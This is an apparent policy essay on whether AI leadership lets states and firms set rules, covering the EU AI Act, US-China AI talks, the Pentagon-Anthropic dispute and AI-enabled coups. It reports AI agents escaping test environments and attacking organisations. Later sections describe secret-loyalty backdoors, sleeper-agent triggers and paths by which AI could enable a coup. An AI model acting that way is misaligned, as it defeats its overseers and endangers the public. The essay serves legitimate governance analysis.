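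Germany hosted a conference in Berlin in 1903, where most governments wanted to require shore stations to accept messages from any ship, whatever its equipment. Britain and Italy, which both had agreements with Marconi, objected. At a second Berlin conference in 1906, Britain and Italy joined 25 other countries in signing a convention that required shore stations and ships to exchange messages regardless of who made their equipment.

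Marconi's supporters won some concessions. A government could exempt particular shore stations if it provided open ones nearby. The duty to exchange messages between ships was in a separate agreement, which Britain and Italy did not sign. A conference in London extended the duty to ships in 1912, a few months after the *Titanic* sank.

The Marconi company lost its closed network but stayed in business. The *Titanic*'s wireless operators worked for it. They first sent the company's distress call, CQD, and then also sent SOS, the German signal that the 1906 conference had adopted.

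Marconi's lead was not enough because the company needed land for its stations, and governments controlled the coasts. Each government could make a licence conditional on accepting everyone's messages. Germany championed openness partly out of self-interest, since an open rule would help its own manufacturer, Telefunken. The case still counts against the idea that the leader writes the rules, because Marconi's rivals got the open network they wanted.

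### American satellites and the votes in Intelsat

The United States was far ahead in communications satellites when it founded Intelsat with ten other countries in August 1964. Intelsat was to own and run a worldwide satellite system. Comsat, a private company Congress had created, was the American member and also managed the system for the other members.

Members voted according to their shares, which reflected how much international telephone traffic each was expected to have. Comsat began with 61%. Its share would shrink as new members joined, but under the agreement it could never fall below 50.6%. Major decisions needed Comsat's votes plus another 12.5 percentage points, so Comsat could block them alone but needed at least one partner to pass them.

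European governments disliked these terms but accepted them, partly because the agreement was temporary. Talks on a permanent agreement began in 1969, and the new terms took effect in 1973. No member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the board, each member's share depended on its use of the system, and Comsat had to hand over management to an international staff within six years. By the 1980s the American share was about a quarter.

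The United States conceded so much because a satellite link needs a ground station at each end. In most of Europe, governments ran the telephone service, so they decided whether to build a station and connect it. An American satellite over the Atlantic was of little commercial use without their cooperation. In the payoff table, this means the United States could not get close to 2.5 on its own.

The United States also tried to use its rockets to protect Intelsat from competition. It agreed to launch Symphonie, a French and German satellite, only if the two countries did not use it commercially. This helped persuade European governments that they needed their own launcher, and the first Ariane rocket flew in 1979. The American lead in satellites gave the United States early control of Intelsat and got the system started quickly, with worldwide coverage by 1969, but the American majority vote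 lasted less than nine years.

### Who controls internet names?

The United States kept control of internet names for longer. American researchers had built the naming system with government money. In 1998 the government handed coordination of the system to ICANN, a new non-profit corporation in California. But the Department of Commerce still had to approve every change to the root zone, the master list of endings such as .com and .fr that computers depend on to find websites.

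Other governments worried that the department could use this power against them. In 2005 the department asked ICANN to delay a new .xxx ending for pornography after American religious groups had complained. At a UN summit in Tunis that November, countries including China, Brazil and Iran wanted to give governments collectively more authority over the internet. They got the Internet Governance Forum, which discusses policy but cannot make binding decisions. In Dubai in 2012, 89 of 144 countries signed a revised telecommunications treaty that critics feared would give governments more say over the internet. The United States and most of Europe refused to sign.

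In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the extent of American internet surveillance. Even the head of ICANN joined other technical leaders in calling for more international oversight. The Commerce Department announced in 2014 that it would give up its role, provided that no government or intergovernmental body took over. Its contract with ICANN ended on 1 October 2016.

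The United States therefore gave up a formal power but chose what would replace it. Companies, engineers and civil society groups now share authority over ICANN with governments, and ICANN remains subject to American law. Opponents of the American system could have set up a rival root zone, but an address that works in only half the world is much less useful than one that works everywhere. Most of them did better under it than they would have alone.

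ICANN also shows that some kinds of control are of little use in a conflict. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Ukraine asked ICANN to cut off .ru addresses. ICANN refused, partly because taking sides would have damaged trust in a single internet.

### A customer is not a follower

In each of these cases, the leader needed others to accept its rules. *Reconceptualizing Technological Leadership* (Fang and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes being ahead from leading others. Usain Bolt was the fastest man in the world, but his competitors did not see him as their leader. Sebastian Coe won two Olympic titles at 1,500 metres and later gained a different kind of influence as president of World Athletics, the sport's governing body.

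They also argue that buying or copying a product does not make anyone a follower. The Chinese company Huawei made advanced, affordable 5G equipment, but the United States banned it and many other countries did the same. The United States had more influence than China over where networks could use the equipment. By the same reasoning, 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models do not mean any government will vote for a Chinese proposal on AI safety.

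Fang and Zhang apply this distinction to the United States and China by analysing policy documents from 2016 to 2025. These documents are better evidence of what the two governments want than of whom they have persuaded. But Fang and Zhang do explain why a state's AI capability cannot determine who sets the rules, since potential followers choose whom to follow according to their own interests.

### Markets, regulators and chokepoints

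Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, thinks a jurisdiction can set worldwide rules without leading in the technology. She calls the EU's ability to do this the "Brussels effect" and develops the idea in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). A foreign company that wants to sell to Europeans has to obey European rules, and it may follow them everywhere if making a separate product for other markets costs too much.

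For this to happen, the EU needs a large market, regulators who can enforce the rules, and stricter standards than other places. Companies must also be unable to avoid the rules by moving, which is why rules about consumers work better than rules about investors. Finally, it must be hard to make a separate version of the product for each market. A manufacturer can easily print a different label for each country, but redesigning a chemical plant for one market may not be worth it.

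Daniel Drezner gives large markets an even bigger role. In *All Politics Is Global* (2007), he argues that effective worldwide regulation usually depends on agreement between the great economic powers, which he identifies as the United States and the EU. If they agree, companies and smaller countries have a strong reason to go along. Otherwise, the result may be rival standards or rules that nobody properly enforces. Today the list of great powers would have to include China, which makes agreement harder.

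In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that a state can gain power from a network hub that many others rely on. It can gather information through the hub or use it as a chokepoint to cut off a rival. To do either, the state needs legal authority over the hub and officials who know how to use that authority.

Their example is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative whose network lets banks send one another payment instructions. More than 11,000 institutions use it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed records at SWIFT's data centre in Virginia and used them to trace terrorist money. In 2012, while the US Congress was considering penalties against SWIFT, the EU ordered it to stop serving sanctioned Iranian banks, and SWIFT disconnected about 30.

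In 2018, President Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored American sanctions. European governments wanted to keep trading with Iran, but SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks. SWIFT was based in Belgium, but the US Treasury had sanctions lawyers, investigators and the power to exclude a bank from the dollar market. Europe set up its own payment channel, INSTEX, which completed only one known transaction before it closed in 2023.

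SWIFT was powerful because so many banks already used it, and a rival with slightly better software would have had nobody to send messages to. For AI, this suggests that a state might gain more from controlling a widely used cloud service or chip factory than from having a model that scores a few points higher on benchmarks. The United States is trying to use such a chokepoint through its export controls on chips.

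A chokepoint is often more useful for stopping something than for making a rival accept new rules, and it becomes less useful as the rival finds alternatives. In November 2026, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said China was ordering few of the H200 chips that Nvidia can still sell there under licence because it was trying to develop its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China also has a chokepoint in rare earths, which manufacturers need for many electronic products. It restricted rare earth exports after the United States raised tariffs in 2025.

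### What can Brussels make American companies do?

The EU's AI Act is the strongest current test of the Brussels effect, because Europe has a large market but no leading AI developer. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026.

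Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their developers, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, and losing access to European customers might cost it more.

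Most leading American developers have at least formally agreed to cooperate. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to comply with the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that reject the code must still comply with the Act.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had attacked three organisations during tests. In September a European Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to "get their house in order" and said that Brussels could recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU threatens AI providers with model recall") that the Commission had never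 before publicly raised the possibility of a recall over actual incidents.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in November that the companies had answered a first set of questions about outside testing and how they monitored their models after release. The Commission had then sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) ("Brussels questions OpenAI and Anthropic again about AI incidents") reports that she acknowledged the Commission did not have a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. In her view, the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing.

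In early December, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* also describes a legal difficulty. The AI Act exempts some research, and these incidents happened during internal testing. The Commission may have to argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of that testing.

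The EU also has limited capacity to regulate AI. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the EU's new enforcement powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Regulators need enough experts to tell whether a developer's explanation is true.

Europe has meanwhile postponed other parts of the Act. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amends it, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. It delays rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, by 16 months to December 2027, and rules for AI in products, such as medical devices, by a year to August 2028. Supporters of the delay pointed out that the technical standards that companies would need were not ready. Companies had also lobbied for more time, and the US government had objected to European technology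 rules in general.

The Omnibus weakened the Act in some ways, but it also banned AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, including "nudification" apps, from 2 December. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they were keeping such apps off their services. The Commission relied on a different law, the Digital Services Act. American companies control the app stores, which are chokepoints, but this law lets the EU put pressure on them. This fits Farrell and Newman's view that legal institutions matter as well as ownership.

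None of this yet amounts to a Brussels effect. American companies' responses to European regulators show that Europe can influence what they do in Europe. Bradford's theory also predicts that they will apply European rules elsewhere. Whether they do probably depends on the rule. A developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities to satisfy European regulators has tested the same model that it sells in Brazil, and training a less safe version for Brazilians would be wasteful. But a company can easily block European users from a particular feature of an app, so it can also respond to strict rules by leaving Europeans out. In 2024 Apple delayed several AI features in the EU, and Meta withheld some of its models there.

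### The United States and China start talking

No government can use fines to make the United States or China comply, so rules between them depend on what each wants. Their delegations discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the talks as candid and constructive. Days later, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

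The United States and China could not agree on what to call the subject. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, and said the leaders had agreed on it. The Chinese text, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes alongside the American one, called it an "AI Dialogue". The disagreement resembles the one in the payoff table, except that the two governments can use different names and still meet.

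The incident channel is close to a pure coordination problem, the kind Krasner found easiest to solve. Suppose an American company's agents escape and break into a Chinese power company. Neither government wants Beijing to mistake this for an attack by the US armed forces, so both gain from a quick way to explain it. But a hotline is useful only if officials know when to use it. The investor Stephen Wu asks in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would be on each end of the line.

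China appeared to want more detailed commitments. Before the next round, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, set out an agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the November China-US AI dialogue discuss?"). The two sides would define and grade serious risks, decide which incidents to report and how quickly, and specify what happens if a government fails to report one. The account also wanted more countries to have a say.

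Trump saw less reason to bargain. He told reporters in September that the United States was at least a year ahead and possibly two, which is two to four times the lead that Epoch AI's scores suggest. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. On this view, a lead is a reason to avoid shared rules, as it was for the United States in remote sensing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence also made it easier for him to approve talks, but considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

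Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* ("Xi Jinping's request to the US to keep AI...") reports that Xi called for cooperation to prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control, while Trump told the wider summit that the United States opposed "globalist regulation" of AI.

The next day Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. But no written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account mentioned human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems, according to volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide on life and death"). In 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed that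 people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more operations, but a general could satisfy it by approving an entire campaign and letting AI choose every target.

The governments had scheduled the next AI dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the first. Neither side appears to have published a result by early December. Another meeting would probably do more to settle how the hotline works than to limit what either country builds.

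### How much does the lead explain?

So far, market access and legal institutions are a better explanation than technical leadership for the rules that AI companies face from abroad. The EU is behind in AI, but it has got answers from the two American companies it is investigating because it has customers they want and a law it can enforce. This is closer to Drezner's view than to Bradford's, since the EU has yet to change how these companies treat anyone outside its borders. The United States also has a large market and can retaliate with tariffs if it thinks European fines are unfair.

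Krasner's account fits relations between the United States and China better. They have agreed on a channel that helps both and burdens neither much, but not on limits that would burden one more than the other. The American lead may have made Washington less willing to accept shared limits, but there is no sign that it has made Beijing accept American ones. China also has its own models and a large home market, so it can do reasonably well without an agreement.

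A lead may still be worth more in AI than it was for Marconi. Marconi's company needed land on other countries' coasts to operate, but an AI developer can sell a model over the internet without building anything abroad. A foreign government can block the service, but if no other model came close, much of the harm would fall on its own hospitals and companies. Open-weight models only months behind the frontier reduce that harm.

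The evidence on the AI Act covers only four months of enforcement. The Commission has not yet fined a developer of a general-purpose model or recalled a model. If the Commission orders OpenAI or Anthropic to change how the company tests agents, the company could change its practices worldwide, challenge the order in court or keep its newest models out of Europe. A worldwide change would be the first strong evidence of a Brussels effect on frontier AI. If the company withdrew its models and European governments then softened the rules to get them back, its technological lead would have shaped the rules.

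## Can a leading state control the AI developers within its borders?

The leading AI developers are based in the United States, within reach of its courts, police and tax inspectors, while the European Commission has to regulate them from abroad. But the US government cannot easily control them, because the American lead in AI belongs to a few private companies and the government needs things from them that it cannot make itself.

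### Better technology or more command

*The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (Johansen and Kruck, 2025) describes a choice every government faces if private companies know more than its own staff. A government that leaves the companies alone gets better technology but has less say over what they build and who gets it. Supervising them closely gives it more say but may slow them down. Doing the work itself gives it the most control, but it then has to manage without the companies' skill.

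Johansen and Kruck expect the choice to depend on fast technological change, which makes the companies' skill more valuable, and on rivalry with other states, which makes control more valuable.

| | Moderate rivalry | Strong rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| **Moderate technological change** | The state and companies develop technology together | The state builds up its own laboratories and staff |
| **Strong technological change** | Companies largely set their own rules | The state relies on companies but binds them with strict rules and penalties |

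The paper tests this on American autonomous weapons since the 1990s. At first the United States spent about 13 times as much on defence as China and AI research was slow, so the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, worked alongside universities and companies. In the 2000s AI improved faster, and the government mostly let companies regulate themselves. In one case, the Army relied so heavily on Boeing to manage Future Combat Systems, a plan to link crewed and uncrewed vehicles, that defence officials struggled to oversee the company. The Pentagon eventually cancelled the programme.

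By 2015 the American advantage in defence spending had shrunk to 3.7 to 1, and the Pentagon tried to build more AI expertise but could not compete with private companies for talent. In the early 2020s, when foreign military competition and competition for talent were both strong, the US government bought more from companies and also imposed stricter rules, including the export controls on chips.

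The dates fit the theory less well than Johansen and Kruck suggest. They treat the mid-2010s as a slow period for AI, partly because patent numbers levelled off. But OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) found that the computing power used in the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012, and AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. If change was fast in those years, the theory predicts strict rules for companies, but the Pentagon was building up its own staff instead. The evidence for the trade-off itself is better, since officials were dissatisfied with each of the first three arrangements and replaced it.

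### How governments lost control of cryptography

Jade Leung, who later became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute, studied three earlier technologies in her 2019 doctoral thesis, *Who Will Govern Artificial Intelligence?* The thesis examines how researchers, as well as states and companies, competed for control of aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography.

Cryptography is the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that a lead brings control, because governments started well ahead. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, worked out how two people could communicate secretly without first sharing a key. GCHQ kept the method secret, but in 1976 two Stanford researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published the same idea, and companies began to build products on it.

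The US government classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would have let officials with legal authority decode private calls. Few customers wanted a telephone the government could listen to, and the plan failed. In 2000 the government lifted most of its export limits. By then anyone who understood the published mathematics could write the software, so the limits hurt American sellers more than foreign buyers.

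Biotechnology researchers meeting at Asilomar in California in 1975 agreed on precautions for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The next year, the US government made similar rules a condition of federal research funding, but companies that paid for their own research did not have to follow them. Aerospace companies had less freedom, because building a fighter is very expensive and few customers other than governments can buy one.

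A finished AI model is easy to copy, like cryptographic software, but training a new one at the frontier takes a huge amount of money and hardware, as aerospace projects do. A state may therefore keep some control over the newest models in its own companies' data centres while losing control of slightly older ones that anyone can download.

Leung predicted that governments would put more pressure on AI companies to serve national defence, that some companies would sell to the state with little friction, and that researchers would lose political influence. The first two predictions have been largely accurate, but the third is harder to judge. In 2018, protests by Google's staff led the company to let a Pentagon contract lapse. In 2026, 38 employees of major AI companies told a federal court that the government was wrong to punish Anthropic, but the Pentagon had already found other suppliers.

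### What each side can threaten

A government can pass laws, award or withdraw contracts, refuse export licences and send the police to a data centre as a last resort. A developer has the expertise, most of the information about its models and the computing power to run them, and it can refuse to sell.

A government can stop AI work more easily than it can get good work done. It can seize servers, but it can't force researchers to have useful ideas, and the best researchers can resign. A developer's power to refuse is also limited, because it works only if the government has no other supplier.

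### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The two sides tested these powers on each other in 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described most of the facts as undisputed in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, and the government gave the company a top-secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months. Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but barred its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and had no technical means of enforcing these contractual limits.

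In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI website. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two restrictions. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put similar wording into every AI contract.

Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct companies to supply what national defence needs. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security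 and the second as essential to it.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic received notice of the formal designations on 4 March. That same morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official handling the negotiations, sent Amodei a new draft of the contract and told him they were "very close".

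**The Pentagon's case** is mainly about who commands the armed forces. Voters choose the president to direct them, and an unelected supplier that can forbid a lawful operation takes over part of that job. Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a limit. An officer with three minutes to stop a missile would not have time to call.

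Michael also worried that Anthropic might build its own moral views into a model before delivering it, without the Pentagon noticing. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in the uses Anthropic had ruled out: mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, and weapons that operate without human involvement.

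Anthropic said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. It also argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI can do with information about Americans. For example, an agency might lawfully hold millions of records, more than any human staff could read, and AI could combine them into a profile of every citizen. A promise to stay within the law would not prevent that. Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

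If the Pentagon did not want either use, the limits would have had little effect on it at first, but every other supplier could then have asked for limits of its own. Anthropic could likewise have dropped the clause without immediately changing how soldiers used Claude, but it would then have had no contractual grounds to object if the Pentagon changed its mind.

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Lin suspended the first designation and the wider bans on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

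Lin also found that the security case was weak. Anthropic could not alter a model or shut it down once the Pentagon had it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI system whose inner workings are hard to understand. The law did not allow Hegseth to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could still choose its suppliers.

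But the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused in April to suspend the second designation while the case continued. The court weighed financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

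Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic admits training Claude to refuse certain tasks, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would make Claude refuse tasks the contract allowed. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but thought the law depended on what a supplier does, not on its motives.

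Both rulings can stand because they concern different designations under different laws. The government made this argument in a filing described in MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). But the judges also disagreed about what counts as a risk. Lin looked for evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its model and found none. Katsas thought it was enough that the company could shape the model and had refused some of the uses the Pentagon wanted.

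On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports the company's argument that the majority's reading would make every government contractor a presumed risk. The objection is serious because every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests. The Pentagon could reply that most of its suppliers have not told it which lawful uses they will refuse.

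On 18 November, the government opposed the request for a rehearing (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The D.C. Circuit had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant one because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

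### What did each side get?

For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work. Other agencies may use Claude, and contractors may use it in their non-defence work. These restrictions are much narrower than the ban Hegseth announced in February.

The Pentagon first asked for Claude without the two limits and did not get it. It never used the Defense Production Act, and it is unclear whether that law could force a company to supply a model on terms the company has never offered. Anthropic kept its limits but lost the Pentagon as a customer. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

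A developer's power over its government seems to depend on how far ahead it is of the next supplier. Suppose the Pentagon values Claude at 100 and the best substitute at 95. It will then accept restrictions that reduce Claude's value by up to 5. If the substitute were worth only 50, the Pentagon would accept a reduction of up to 50. The short leads between American companies therefore strengthen their government's bargaining position, but they make it harder for any one company to insist on safety terms.

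Events after February fit this account. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity. Within weeks senior White House officials were discussing collaboration with Anthropic, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun deploying the model, although government lawyers were still calling the company a security risk. The armed forces also could not stop using Claude immediately. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a March Washington Post report that they were still using it to support the bombing campaign in Iran.

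The damage to Anthropic also shows how much a government can hurt a company without passing a law. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the designation, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if the measures stood in full. A smaller company might have given in before a judge ruled.

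### Can the government tell what it is controlling?

A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler argued in *The War Ledger* (1980) that a state's resources count only as far as its government can make use of them. They multiplied the size of the economy by a measure of political capacity. Leaving out foreign aid, which they treated separately, the formula is

power = national output × (taxes collected / taxes expected)

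The expected figure is what a typical government would collect from an economy of the same kind. If two countries have equal economies, but one collects 50% more than expected and the other 50% less, the first is three times as powerful on this measure. Organski and Kugler used it to explain wars in which the side with fewer resources, such as North Vietnam, did surprisingly well.

For AI, the equivalent question is how much of its companies' knowledge a government can use. Tax revenue is a poor guide to that. The United States raises trillions of dollars a year, but officials who know how to collect taxes can't necessarily tell whether a model would help someone make a pathogen.

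Britain has put more money into that kind of skill than the United States has. In 2025, its AI Security Institute listed a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff on its website. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of a federal standards agency. In 2024, Congress allotted up to $10 million to the centre's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. The British budget was roughly eight times as large, although most of the leading developers are American. The gap is smaller in practice, because the American centre can draw on other experts in its agency and elsewhere in government.

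Both bodies find it hard to recruit because AI companies pay much more. The British institute has advertised research jobs at £65,000 to £145,000, and the top salary on the ordinary US federal pay scale was $195,200 in 2025. Sam Altman said that year that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million, about 500 times that federal salary. Governments can still attract people who want to work on public safety or who value access to many companies' models, but they can't outbid the companies.

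The United States and Britain set up their AI safety institutes without giving them a legal right to inspect models. Both institutes have relied on agreements with developers, such as those that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the American institute in August 2024. Developers have let both institutes test models before release, and this voluntary testing can reveal a lot, but the developer decides what to share and how long the testers get. The European Commission, by contrast, has strong legal powers but few staff to use them.

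### Which American measures can compel a company?

Johansen and Kruck's theory would predict strict federal rules in 2026, because AI was advancing quickly and rivalry with China was strong. The government took a hard line on military use but moved away from strict rules on safety. In January 2025 Trump revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI, and that December he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

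The states have legislated anyway, so a developer now faces several measures with very different force.

| Measure | What it asks of a developer | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A published safety plan and reports of serious incidents | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar plans, with reports of incidents within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
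| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No legal penalty |
| Federal Trade Commission investigation | Documents and testimony | A court can order it to comply |
| Pentagon contract terms | Permission for any lawful use | Loss of defence work |

The two state laws can require a company to disclose information, but they mostly let the company decide whether its model is safe enough to release. The fines are also small for the largest developers. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $3 million about every 80 minutes. Disclosure may matter more than the fine, because customers, employees and opponents in court can use a published safety plan against a company that ignores it.

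California lawmakers have also considered who should check the developers' claims. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let state-approved private organisations certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state. Both bills could have made outside checks more common or more trustworthy, but neither would have given the state itself the right to examine a model without the developer's consent.

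Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House accord on 29 September. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but nobody can enforce it in court. A company might comply anyway to please Trump, who had recently shown what he could do to a supplier he disliked. The president therefore has influence over the companies, but the public has no right to see whether they have complied.

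The Federal Trade Commission has legal power to get information. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). But the main law it enforces covers unfair or deceptive business practices and unfair competition, so it better suits a case against a company that lied about its precautions than one against a company that openly built something dangerous.

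None of these measures gives the federal government a routine way to examine a new model and block its release. The most forceful is the Pentagon's power as a customer, which it used to remove a developer's restrictions.

### When a small group has the best AI

In the extreme case, the people who control the best AI could use it to take over the state. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, examines how this could happen. These people might be a company's executives, or a head of government with a few allies.

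People who attempt coups have always needed help. The hardliners who tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991 included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, but commanders would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Davidson and his co-authors worry that AI could do the work of soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse.

Suppose a plot needs 200 people, and each has a 1% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.99^200, or about 13%. If AI replaces all but ten of them, that chance rises to about 90%. These figures are invented, and in a real plot one person's refusal often encourages others, which would make a large human conspiracy even harder to sustain.

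Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier:

- **Open loyalty.** A leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him or her personally. A human soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd, but a drone might have no such scruple.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone at a developer trains a model to behave normally until a certain moment and then to serve that person. The model helps to build its successors and passes the loyalty on. The government, suspecting nothing, installs it throughout its armed forces.
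- **Exclusive access.** A few people control AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons, and use it before others can catch up.

Some evidence suggests that secret loyalties are technically possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. This somewhat supports the Pentagon's worry about hidden preferences in a model, though the worry applies to every supplier, not just Anthropic.

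Inspectors can find hidden goals in a model if they have enough access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden goal and challenged four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the team that failed was the only one that could not examine the model's parameters and training data. One exercise with a planted goal is weak evidence that inspectors would catch someone skilled at hiding one, but it suggests that a government should ask for more than the chance to question a finished model.

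A company attempting a coup would have no army. The state could cut off its electricity and arrest its executives, and robots or weapons take time to build and are hard to hide. These are strong reasons to doubt that a company acting alone could succeed. They are weaker if the armed forces already run on the company's software, and they do not apply to a president or general who commands soldiers from the start.

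Rivals are a further obstacle, because while several developers are within weeks or months of one another, a government attacked by one could turn to another's model for help. An attack that relies on exclusive access therefore requires a much longer lead than any developer has today, or AI progress so fast that a lead of a few weeks is enough. A secret loyalty in a model the government already uses requires no lead over rivals.

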